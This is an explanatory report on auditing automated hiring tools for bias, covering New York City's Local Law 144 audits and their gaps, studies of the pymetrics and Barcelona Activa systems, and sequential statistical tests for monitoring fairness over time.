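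The law doesn't apply if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%. If the employer splits the interview into two criteria worth 30% each, the law applies because the score now carries more weight than any other criterion. The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so an employer can use an unaudited tool to search a résumé database.

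An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Employers are legally responsible for having the tool audited, although a vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers.

### Two kinds of impact ratio

If the tool makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor computes the usual impact ratio from the groups' selection rates. This gives 23 ratios, one for each of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and 14 combinations of sex and race.

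If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio is

scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

Few employers use the median as their cut-off, and a disparity can be much larger at the cut-off they do use. Suppose the scores in two equally large groups, A and B, follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the overall median, so the published ratio is 0.85. An employer with few vacancies might set a cut-off that only 10% of group A reaches. About 6.9% of group B would reach it, for a ratio of 0.69.

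The rules don't require a significance test, and small groups can make the ratios almost meaningless. In one of the City of New York's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so this one could be omitted. But in the city's other example, a group of four men makes up just over 2% of the 168 applicants, so it is included. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If only two had, its ratio would have been 0.67.

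Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. They may combine records from several employers, and the city's guidance says the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may instead use test data, defined as any data not drawn from employers' real use of the tool. The department has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data. It forbids auditors from estimating anyone's race, which rules out the surname-and-address method used at Upstart and Meta. The ban avoids that method's errors, but it also excludes applicants who don't state their race from the calculation.

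The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, each group's numbers and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It doesn't have to report results for each job, or test for discrimination by age or disability. It also doesn't have to act on a bad ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

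### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students in late 2023 to look for audits as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the hiring tool. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

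These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law covers it. An employer that posted no audit might not use an automated hiring tool, might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The team contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

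Employers have a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio below 0.80 can help someone sue them. A lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines, which the team calculated could reach at most $547,500 a year. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published results are consistent with employers withholding bad audits, but don't prove it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, while some people in the auditing business believe that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test.

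Some employers responded by no longer using the tools. One told the Cornell team that it did not use them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported the same reaction among other employers. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the replacement hiring process is, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

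### What 116 audits contained

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

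At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This figure isn't directly comparable to the Cornell team's nine in 386, which counts individual ratios, not audits. If 2.3% of all ratios fell below 0.80 at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each would include at least one. Many of the groups are also small, so some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

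Missing information was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

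s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The race of another 100 applicants is unknown, and the audit does not report how many of them the tool selected. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. If the White selection rate stays at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45.

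By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require.

About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which could be misleading. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance, so the ratios will be close to 1 even if the real tool is biased.

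Other reports left it unclear whose applicants the auditor had studied. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share data, but readers could not tell how much of it came from each company.

The annual audits also gave limited information about change over time. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had a 2024 successor, and some of the successors seemed to use records from the same period as the earlier reports. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier result. The reports generally lacked a version number, so readers could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a change to the tool. In addition, 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the divisor is the highest group's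 rate.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that his office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city department responsible handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post a bias audit.

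The audit made 13 recommendations. The department agreed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI told employers to expect stricter enforcement, but it sells bias audits and benefits if employers believe this. In August 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation legal briefing still cited the audit's finding of "significant enforcement gaps" as a leading development for employers. The city has promised better enforcement, but so far there is little public evidence that employers have changed their behaviour.

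### How pooling hides a disparity

Even with full compliance, the method would have a serious flaw, because the city lets auditors combine results from different jobs. Suppose one tool screens people for two jobs. Job 1 is easier to get, and more Black than White applicants apply for it. Job 2 is harder to get, and more White than Black applicants apply for it.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
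|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass comfortably. The combined figures look better for Black applicants only because more of them applied for the job with the higher selection rate. The combined gap also isn't statistically significant, with a z-score of about 1.0.

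Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants for job 1 and 20% for job 2, regardless of race. If 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants apply for job 1, and the rest apply for job 2, the pooled ratio is 0.54.

An auditor can avoid this mistake and still use data from many jobs by first comparing applicants within each job. If the tool had selected Black applicants at the same rates as White applicants, it would have selected 180 for job 1 and 40 for job 2, or 220 in total. It selected 165, a ratio of 0.75. A standard significance test that makes the comparison job by job gives a z-score of about 3.5. This method keeps the statistical advantage of a large sample, which is the best argument for pooling. It can still hide one bad job among many good ones, so the auditor should also report the larger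 jobs separately.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Pooling mattered in practice at pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

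The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended about 58% of the applicants for a position. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look closely at applicants the model did not recommend.

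An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had pooled all the applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled theirs, then repeated the analysis for each position. They counted adverse impact when the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce false alarms, so they also used a correction designed to limit these to about 5% of the flagged positions.

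| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group applying to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |

Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The positions that still showed adverse impact after the correction were about a tenth of the total but received a quarter of the applications, because they were more popular than most. If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers,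 says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but in the paper the 26% is a share of applications.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release, and an outside study it funded had found that seven of its models were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. One plausible explanation for the disparities is that a position's applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics used to check the model, though the 2026 study didn't test this. If so, that is a good reason to measure a tool on its actual applicants after release.

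About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the harm, partly because positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race dropped out of the analysis. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't say whether the disparities were justified or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. They also don't know whom the employers hired. The records end before New York began enforcing its law, so the study doesn't show that any particular audit missed a disparity, but it does show that the kind of pooled calculation the city accepts would have missed these. Pymetrics, which another company bought in August 2022, does not appear to have responded publicly to the new findings.

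### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor's hiring tool, it may reject the same people every time. Researchers call this systemic rejection. It need not follow racial lines, so an impact ratio can miss it.

To measure it, Bommasani and colleagues compared what happened with what would have happened if each position's decision were independent of the others. If an applicant tries for k positions with rejection rates r₁ to r_k, the chance of independent rejection by all of them is

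r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k.

If hiring decisions were independent, an applicant to four positions would be rejected from all four about 3% of the time, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. Part of the reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. Some employers also shared the same model, which left an applicant rejected by one of them little chance of a different result at another.

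The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions linked to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

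It is harder to show that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections. Weak candidates would fail repeatedly even if every employer used a different method, and the study doesn't measure candidates' quality. The study compares its results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections did look independent. But the résumés in that experiment were meant to be equally appealing. With no weak candidates, one would expect little repeated rejection whether or not the employers shared a vendor. The reuse of old game results is therefore better evidence of a vendor effect than this comparison.

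*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, raises a different objection, to the claim that a shared algorithm must shut more people out. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. If the firms hire in turn from one ranking, a candidate whom the first firm passes over can still get a job at the second, because the top candidate has gone. This is a good objection, but it applies less well to pymetrics, which used a fixed cut-off. Someone who scored below 0.5 stayed below it however many higher-scoring candidates had found work elsewhere.

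### Five years at Barcelona Activa

The New York audits examine a tool, but software is often only one part of a hiring process. Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Staff turn each vacancy into search terms, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and pick a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

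Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less balanced. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the platform and staff together shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, so the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.786. The ratio was 1.01 for lower-paid jobs, 0.83 for higher-paid jobs, 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs.

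The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the agency had no record of retraining a model or trying to fix the problem. An audit in the first year would have given a very different result from one in the last. But the overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink when all rates fall.

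By a rough calculation, the general decline could account for more than half of the narrowing. If there were equal numbers of men and women and men had the higher rate, the 2017 figures imply rates of about 21% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 0.69. With the same ratio and half the overall rate, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.3 points. The rest of the narrowing reflects a real rise in the ratio, to about 0.87. The cause is unknown, but women may have become more successful, or the mix of candidates and vacancies may have changed.

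The data do not show how much of any disparity came from the software. They contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of records do not list the candidate's sex. The agency did not record which search terms its staff used or whom the platform left out. It also did not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the reassuring figure for hires may be less reliable than the figures for shortlists. The data include no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records.

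Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have found that this system did not discriminate, which seems too strong. New York's formula compares the people a tool moves forward, here probably the shortlist, and the 2017 ratio of 0.69 would have failed the four-fifths rule. A better criticism is that New York's law might not have applied, since TalentClue searches a database of registered people rather than applicants for a specific job.

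She also recommends continuous evaluation, supported by independent firms, and has a commercial interest in that advice. She founded and runs Eticas.ai, which audits AI systems and has built software for complying with the New York law (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Her interest doesn't affect the arithmetic on the shortlists, but it is a reason for more caution about the claim that continuous evaluation is the right remedy.

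### What annual audits are good for

Barcelona Activa could not fully inspect the process it was responsible for, because TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how it matches and ranks people. The platform also lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody knows how often they did, because the agency kept no record.

New York's law makes employers responsible for the audit, but usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's software or training data, as Wright and colleagues point out. The rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

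Secrecy hinders explaining a disparity more than finding it. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio from just the decisions and each person's group. But they have to run the software on cases they choose to find out whether a particular input causes the gap, or whether another model would reduce it. A vendor can allow that without publishing its code. Pymetrics ran applicants through hundreds of models for outside researchers, and Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface for testing a system without seeing its parameters.

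Annual audits still have advantages. They take little work compared with the years spent at Upstart, since an auditor can compute the ratios from a table of decisions. Outsiders do the work, and a common formula should let people compare one tool with another. The law may also make employers measure what their tools do for the first time. In practice, the tools are hard to compare because the reports use different data and even differ in which group's rate they divide by. The auditors' independence is also limited, because an employer or vendor can choose the auditor without the city's approval and keep a bad result to itself.

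Most of these faults could be fixed without abandoning yearly audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register of audits in a standard format, with version numbers and ranges that allow for missing data. Reporting ratios for each job would deal with the pooling problem. If employers had to register a tool before using it, the city would also have a list to check, though it would still need a clearer definition of who the law covers.

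The delay is harder to fix. An audit done in January on the previous year's records remains valid until the following January, when the oldest of those records are two years old. The rules don't require a new audit when the vendor changes its model. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the next audit may combine the results of twelve models. Suppose each model handles the same number of applicants and selects the same share of men. If the first eleven have a ratio of 1.0 for women and the newest has a ratio of 0.60, the combined ratio is 0.97.

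## Statistical tests that can run without stopping, from 2023

When a vendor replaces its model every month, an annual audit is soon out of date. Companies have for years sold software that checks more often. But an ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the auditor tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who tests every day will eventually find a "significant" disparity even in a perfectly fair system.

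Sequential tests, which statisticians have developed since the 1940s, avoid this problem because an auditor can check the result after every new decision without raising the false-alarm rate. In 2023, researchers adapted a recent kind of sequential test to bias auditing.

### Windows, thresholds and alerts

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a bias monitor called SageMaker Clarify. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example in which the customer sets an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference between two groups' selection rates, and the software recalculates that difference every two days from the previous two days' decisions.

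Two days may bring in very few decisions, so the measured gap can fall outside the allowed range by chance. Clarify therefore draws random resamples from the window, recalculates the gap in each, and uses the spread to build a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true gap. It sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

This prevents many false alarms but can miss large disparities. Suppose each window contains 100 men and 100 women, and the tool's true pass rates are 40% for men and 20% for women. The gap is twice the limit, but with a 95% interval, the measured gap must exceed about 22 points to trigger an alert, which would happen in only about a third of windows. A range in percentage points also works poorly for tools that pass few people. A tool that passes 10% of men and 1% of women has an impact ratio of 0.1, but its nine-point gap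 is within the range.

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, tested the alarm on a standard dataset in which the gap between groups was 19.9 points. An allowed range of 21.9 points either way should produce no alarms, while a range of 10.9 points, or of zero, should always produce one. They tested each range 100 times. With about 2,000 records, the alarm was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time for the widest and narrowest ranges, and slightly less often for the middle one.

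The final setup uses samples of 200 and only five resamples, although five was the only number of resamples that had not given good results when no alarm was due. The system can run every hour, so if even 10% of its checks on a fair model went wrong, it would raise two or three false alarms a day.

AWS closed Clarify and Model Monitor, the service that runs Clarify's checks on a schedule, to new customers on July 30, 2026. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS tells customers to calculate the bias measures themselves, since they are "standardized arithmetic". The formulas are standardized, but deciding when a gap is large and certain enough to act on is much less so.

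*FairCanary*, a research system by Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2021), measures the gap differently. They objected that most fairness measures depend on a cut-off chosen more or less arbitrarily. Moving the cut-off can create or hide a disparity.

FairCanary therefore compares the scores themselves. It sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal bins, and calculates for each bin b

average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b.

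With ten bins, this compares the top tenth of women with the top tenth of men, then the next tenth of each, and so on. The calculation needs no true outcomes, and it would reveal a disparity that appears only when an employer raises its cut-off. But the operator still has to choose the groups, how often to measure, and an arbitrary threshold for how large a difference triggers an alert.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

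If an auditor applies an ordinary 5% test to each month's new decisions from a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%.

The auditor could instead run each test on all the data collected so far. Successive tests then share data, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly. It still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if the auditor never stops.

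The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. With 12 looks, each test must meet a 0.4% threshold, so z must pass about 2.87 instead of 1.96. For the tool in the earlier example, which passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the gap would typically become significant at about 900 applicants per group instead of 420. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month, that would take nine months instead of five.

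An auditor who checked daily for a year would need about 1,600 applicants per group, more than would apply in that time. With this correction, the more often an auditor checks, the longer it takes to find any bias. Medical statisticians have less wasteful corrections, but these generally require a maximum sample size set in advance, which a deployed system doesn't have.

### A bet against the system

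Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, proposed a test with no schedule at all. They imagine a sceptic who bets that a system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on one pair of decisions at a time, one from each group. Let Y₀ be 1 if the man in the pair passes and 0 if he doesn't, and let Y₁ be the same for the woman. Each bet multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

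1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁).

The sceptic picks λ, a number between −1 and 1, before seeing the pair. A positive λ is a bet that men pass more often, and a larger λ puts more of the money at risk. With λ = 0.15, wealth grows by 15% if only the man passes and shrinks by 15% if only the woman does. It stays the same if both pass or both fail.

If men and women pass at the same rate, Y₀ − Y₁ is zero on average, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. This holds even if the sceptic changes λ after every pair based on all results so far, because no choice of stake can make a fair game profitable on average. The sceptic's expected wealth therefore stays at 1 for as long as the game lasts.

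This leads to Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. If the system is fair, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops playing on reaching 20. If that happened with a probability above 5%, those wins alone would make the expected wealth greater than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. So an auditor who declares a system unfair when wealth reaches 20 will wrongly accuse a fair one at most 5% of the time. This limit holds however many times the auditor checks, because the inequality bounds the chance that wealth ever reaches 20.

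For the tool with pass rates of 30% and 24%, only the man passes in 0.30 × 0.76 = 22.8% of pairs, and only the woman passes in 0.70 × 0.24 = 16.8%. The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

0.228 ln(1 + λ) + 0.168 ln(1 − λ)

per pair. This is largest when λ = (0.228 − 0.168) / (0.228 + 0.168) ≈ 0.15, where it equals about 0.0046. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so at the average growth rate wealth reaches 20 after roughly 660 pairs.

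| Method | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| One ordinary test | about 420 |
| Monthly tests for a year, corrected | about 900 |
| Daily tests for a year, corrected | about 1,600 |
| Betting, with unlimited looks and the best fixed bet | about 660 |

The number of pairs an audit needs varies widely by chance. By a rough calculation, half of such audits would reach 20 within about 500 pairs, but one in ten would need more than 1,300.

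The figure of 660 is also somewhat optimistic, because the auditor would have to know the pass rates to choose the best bet. Chugg and colleagues use a standard learning rule that starts at λ = 0, adjusts the bet after each pair and never stakes more than half the wealth. The rule takes time to learn, and their proof guarantees much less wealth than the best bet would earn. If the observed gap stays at six points, the guaranteed wealth would not reach 20 until about 5,400 pairs. Actual results should usually be much better than this lower bound.

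If Δ is the gap between the groups' rates, the expected number of pairs until the alarm is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)).

Halving the gap therefore requires somewhat more than four times as many pairs. Lowering the false-alarm rate, α, adds far fewer pairs because α appears only inside the logarithm.

If an audit has to end early because the money runs out, Chugg and colleagues allow one last step, in which the auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and declares the system unfair if wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 10 and α = 0.05, the chance of an adverse finding is 50%. The step is mathematically valid, but a court seems unlikely to accept a verdict that depended on a random draw.

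### Allowing a tolerance

Few real systems have a gap of exactly zero, and with enough data the test will detect any lasting difference, however trivial. Chugg and colleagues therefore give a version that tolerates gaps up to ε. The sceptic divides the starting money between two games, one for each direction, with payoffs

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − ε),

and the auditor raises the alarm when either game has multiplied its stake by 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% test. The required sample now depends on Δ − ε, the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. With pass rates of 30% and 24% and a tolerance of five points, the excess is only one point. Even with the best fixed bet, the alarm would take about 29,000 pairs.

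An auditor could test the four-fifths rule in a similar way by betting on 0.8Y₀ − Y₁. For this tool the average is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.24 = 0, so the sceptic has no advantage and the test is unlikely ever to raise an alarm. The tool is unfair by the zero-gap standard but acceptable under the 1978 guideline, and collecting more data would not change that disagreement.

### How the bets performed

Chugg and colleagues tested the method on data about credit defaults, US census incomes, and health insurance. They trained models that violated equal opportunity, then compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a gap chance produces. They ran the permutation test after every batch of new data, either at the same significance level each time or with a correction that halved the level at each test.

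The uncorrected test occasionally detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only in cases where it also flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. The corrected test was slower than the betting test, which stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at a given rate.

Halving the significance level at each look is an unusually harsh correction, since the tenth look is tested at about 0.005%. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence against naive repeated testing, but weaker evidence that betting is the best alternative. The paper doesn't compare betting with other sequential tests and refers readers elsewhere for that comparison.

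The method can also use data that an organisation collected for another purpose. If people from one region appear in a lender's files at twice their share of the population, the auditor gives each of them half the weight. In the insurance experiment, samples skewed by region delayed the alarm but did not cause extra false alarms. The weighting works only if the auditor knows, or can put limits on, how the sample differs from the population.

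Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* lets the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results, for example by looking harder at a group whose first few decisions seemed odd. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* deals with questions such as whether customers of different races pay different prices for car insurance after allowing for neighbourhood risk. Earlier tests of this kind required the auditor to know exactly how one of the variables depended on the factors held fixed. The new test estimates that relationship as the data arrive.

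### Disparities that come and go

A betting test still works if a system is fair at first and becomes unfair later. Chugg and colleagues ran a fair model for 400 steps, then replaced it with an unfair one, and the betting test again did better than the corrected permutation test. In theory, if a lasting gap opens at pair n, the expected wait from then on is of the same order as if the gap had existed from the start.

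The test may never catch a gap that opens and then closes. Chugg and colleagues guarantee detection only for gaps that stay open from some point on, and they argue that requiring an alarm for every temporary gap would be too strict.

Suppose pass rates are 30% and 24% for 200 pairs, and the vendor then happens to release a fair model that passes 27% of both groups. At the average growth rate, the sceptic's wealth will have reached only about 2.5 by then. If the sceptic keeps staking 15%, that wealth will typically fall back to about 1 over the next 200 pairs. The auditor then has nothing to report, even though all 200 women in the first batch had a lower chance of passing.

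The test checks whether the system has been fair the whole time, so an alarm in December may come from a model that the vendor withdrew in June. The auditor has to examine the period in which the test's wealth grew before blaming the current model.

One remedy is to start a new game whenever the model changes, so that old data can't weaken or distort the evidence about the new version. But 12 separate games, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, bring back the original problem of accumulating false alarms. The auditor can avoid this by dividing one starting stake among 12 monthly games and raising the alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20. A single game might then have to multiply its stake by up to 240 to raise the alarm. At the ideal growth rate, this takes about 1,200 pairs, so each model would have to stay in use long enough to supply that many.

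### Estimating how fair a system is now

Another line of research produces a running estimate instead of an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues designed runtime monitors to estimate the current gap, with a margin of error, after every new observation. The current gap can differ from the average over all observations. If the gap is ten points for 500 pairs and zero for the next 500, the average is five points, which matches neither the earlier gap nor the current one.

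The paper illustrates the method with a coin whose bias changes. The coin's initial chance of landing heads is unknown, but each head raises that chance by a known amount and each tail lowers it by the same amount. The monitor subtracts the accumulated changes from each result, averages the adjusted results to estimate the initial chance, then adds the changes back to estimate the current chance. If the step is 0.01 and the coin lands heads, heads, tails, the adjusted results are 1, 0.99 and −0.02, which average about 0.66. By the third toss the chance had risen by 0.02, so the estimate for that toss is about 0.68. An estimate from three tosses is very unreliable, but it improves with more tosses.

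In the lending example, the monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one, so each outcome moves the average of a group of N people by 1/N. In simulations, the monitor's intervals matched the true difference throughout, and each update took about three millionths of a second. A lender that cared only about profit ended up with a smaller disparity in scores than one that followed equal opportunity, which no audit of the lending rule itself would have revealed.

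The monitor doesn't require information about how the bank makes decisions, which makes it attractive to an outside auditor. But it does require the exact effect of each event on the group's average, each applicant's score and group, and immediate data on whether the borrower repaid. The simulation provided all of this by design. Real credit scores also change for reasons that one bank never sees. If an auditor tracks selection rates, a vendor's unannounced new model changes them by an amount that nobody outside the company knows.

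The margin of error also depends on what the auditor wants to be sure of. Cano and colleagues distinguish an interval that is probably right at any given moment from one that is probably right at every moment. For a selection rate that never changes, let t be the number of decisions and δ the permitted chance of error. The margins are

√(ln(2/δ) / 2t) for one given moment, and

√(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t) for all moments together.

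With 1,000 decisions and δ = 0.05, the two margins are 4.3 and 9.4 percentage points. An auditor who uses the narrower margin and raises an alarm the first time it excludes the permitted value has the repeated-testing problem again. The 2023 lending monitor guarantees only the narrower margin. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) extends the group's earlier monitors with guarantees that cover all moments.

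Even a correct interval can mislead if the system changes in a way the auditor hasn't considered. Cano and colleagues describe a system that alternates between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and uses each for a long time before switching. A monitor designed for a single coin will report a bias with high confidence, although heads and tails balance out in the long run. A seasonal employer might look biased every summer for the same reason. To avoid this error, the auditor has to know roughly how long such phases last.

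Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can predict long-run fairness if the system may change in any way, because however long it has behaved one way, it could start doing the opposite tomorrow. Measurement can establish that a system has been fair so far, but certifying it for next month also requires a promise from the vendor about what changes it will make to the system.

### Auditing with a limited number of questions

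Some auditors can't watch a system's real decisions as it makes them. They can only send it cases and record the answers, and each answer may cost money. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that these auditors can use to find a system either fair or unfair.

Their test measures how well two explanations fit the answers so far. One is that the gap exceeds a tolerance δ, and the other is that it doesn't. After t answers the auditor calculates

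Λ = ln(highest likelihood with a gap above δ / highest likelihood with a gap of δ or less).

The likelihood is the probability of getting exactly these answers, given a pair of selection rates, and the auditor uses whichever permitted rates make it highest. If Λ reaches 2.77, meaning the answers fit a violation 16 times better than compliance, the auditor finds a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the auditor finds that the system complies. Between those limits, the auditor asks another question, up to 4,000 in total.

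Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and the system approves 40% of men and 30% of women. With 500 men and 500 women, Λ is about 1.4 and the audit continues. With 1,100 of each, Λ is about 3.0 and the auditor finds a violation.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using sex as the protected trait and a tolerance of five points. They compared three kinds of access for the auditor: the yes-or-no decision alone, the probability behind it, or the logit, which is the raw number the model converts into a probability. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs for one of their models on two datasets, ACS and Adult.

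| Measure and dataset | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, ACS | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
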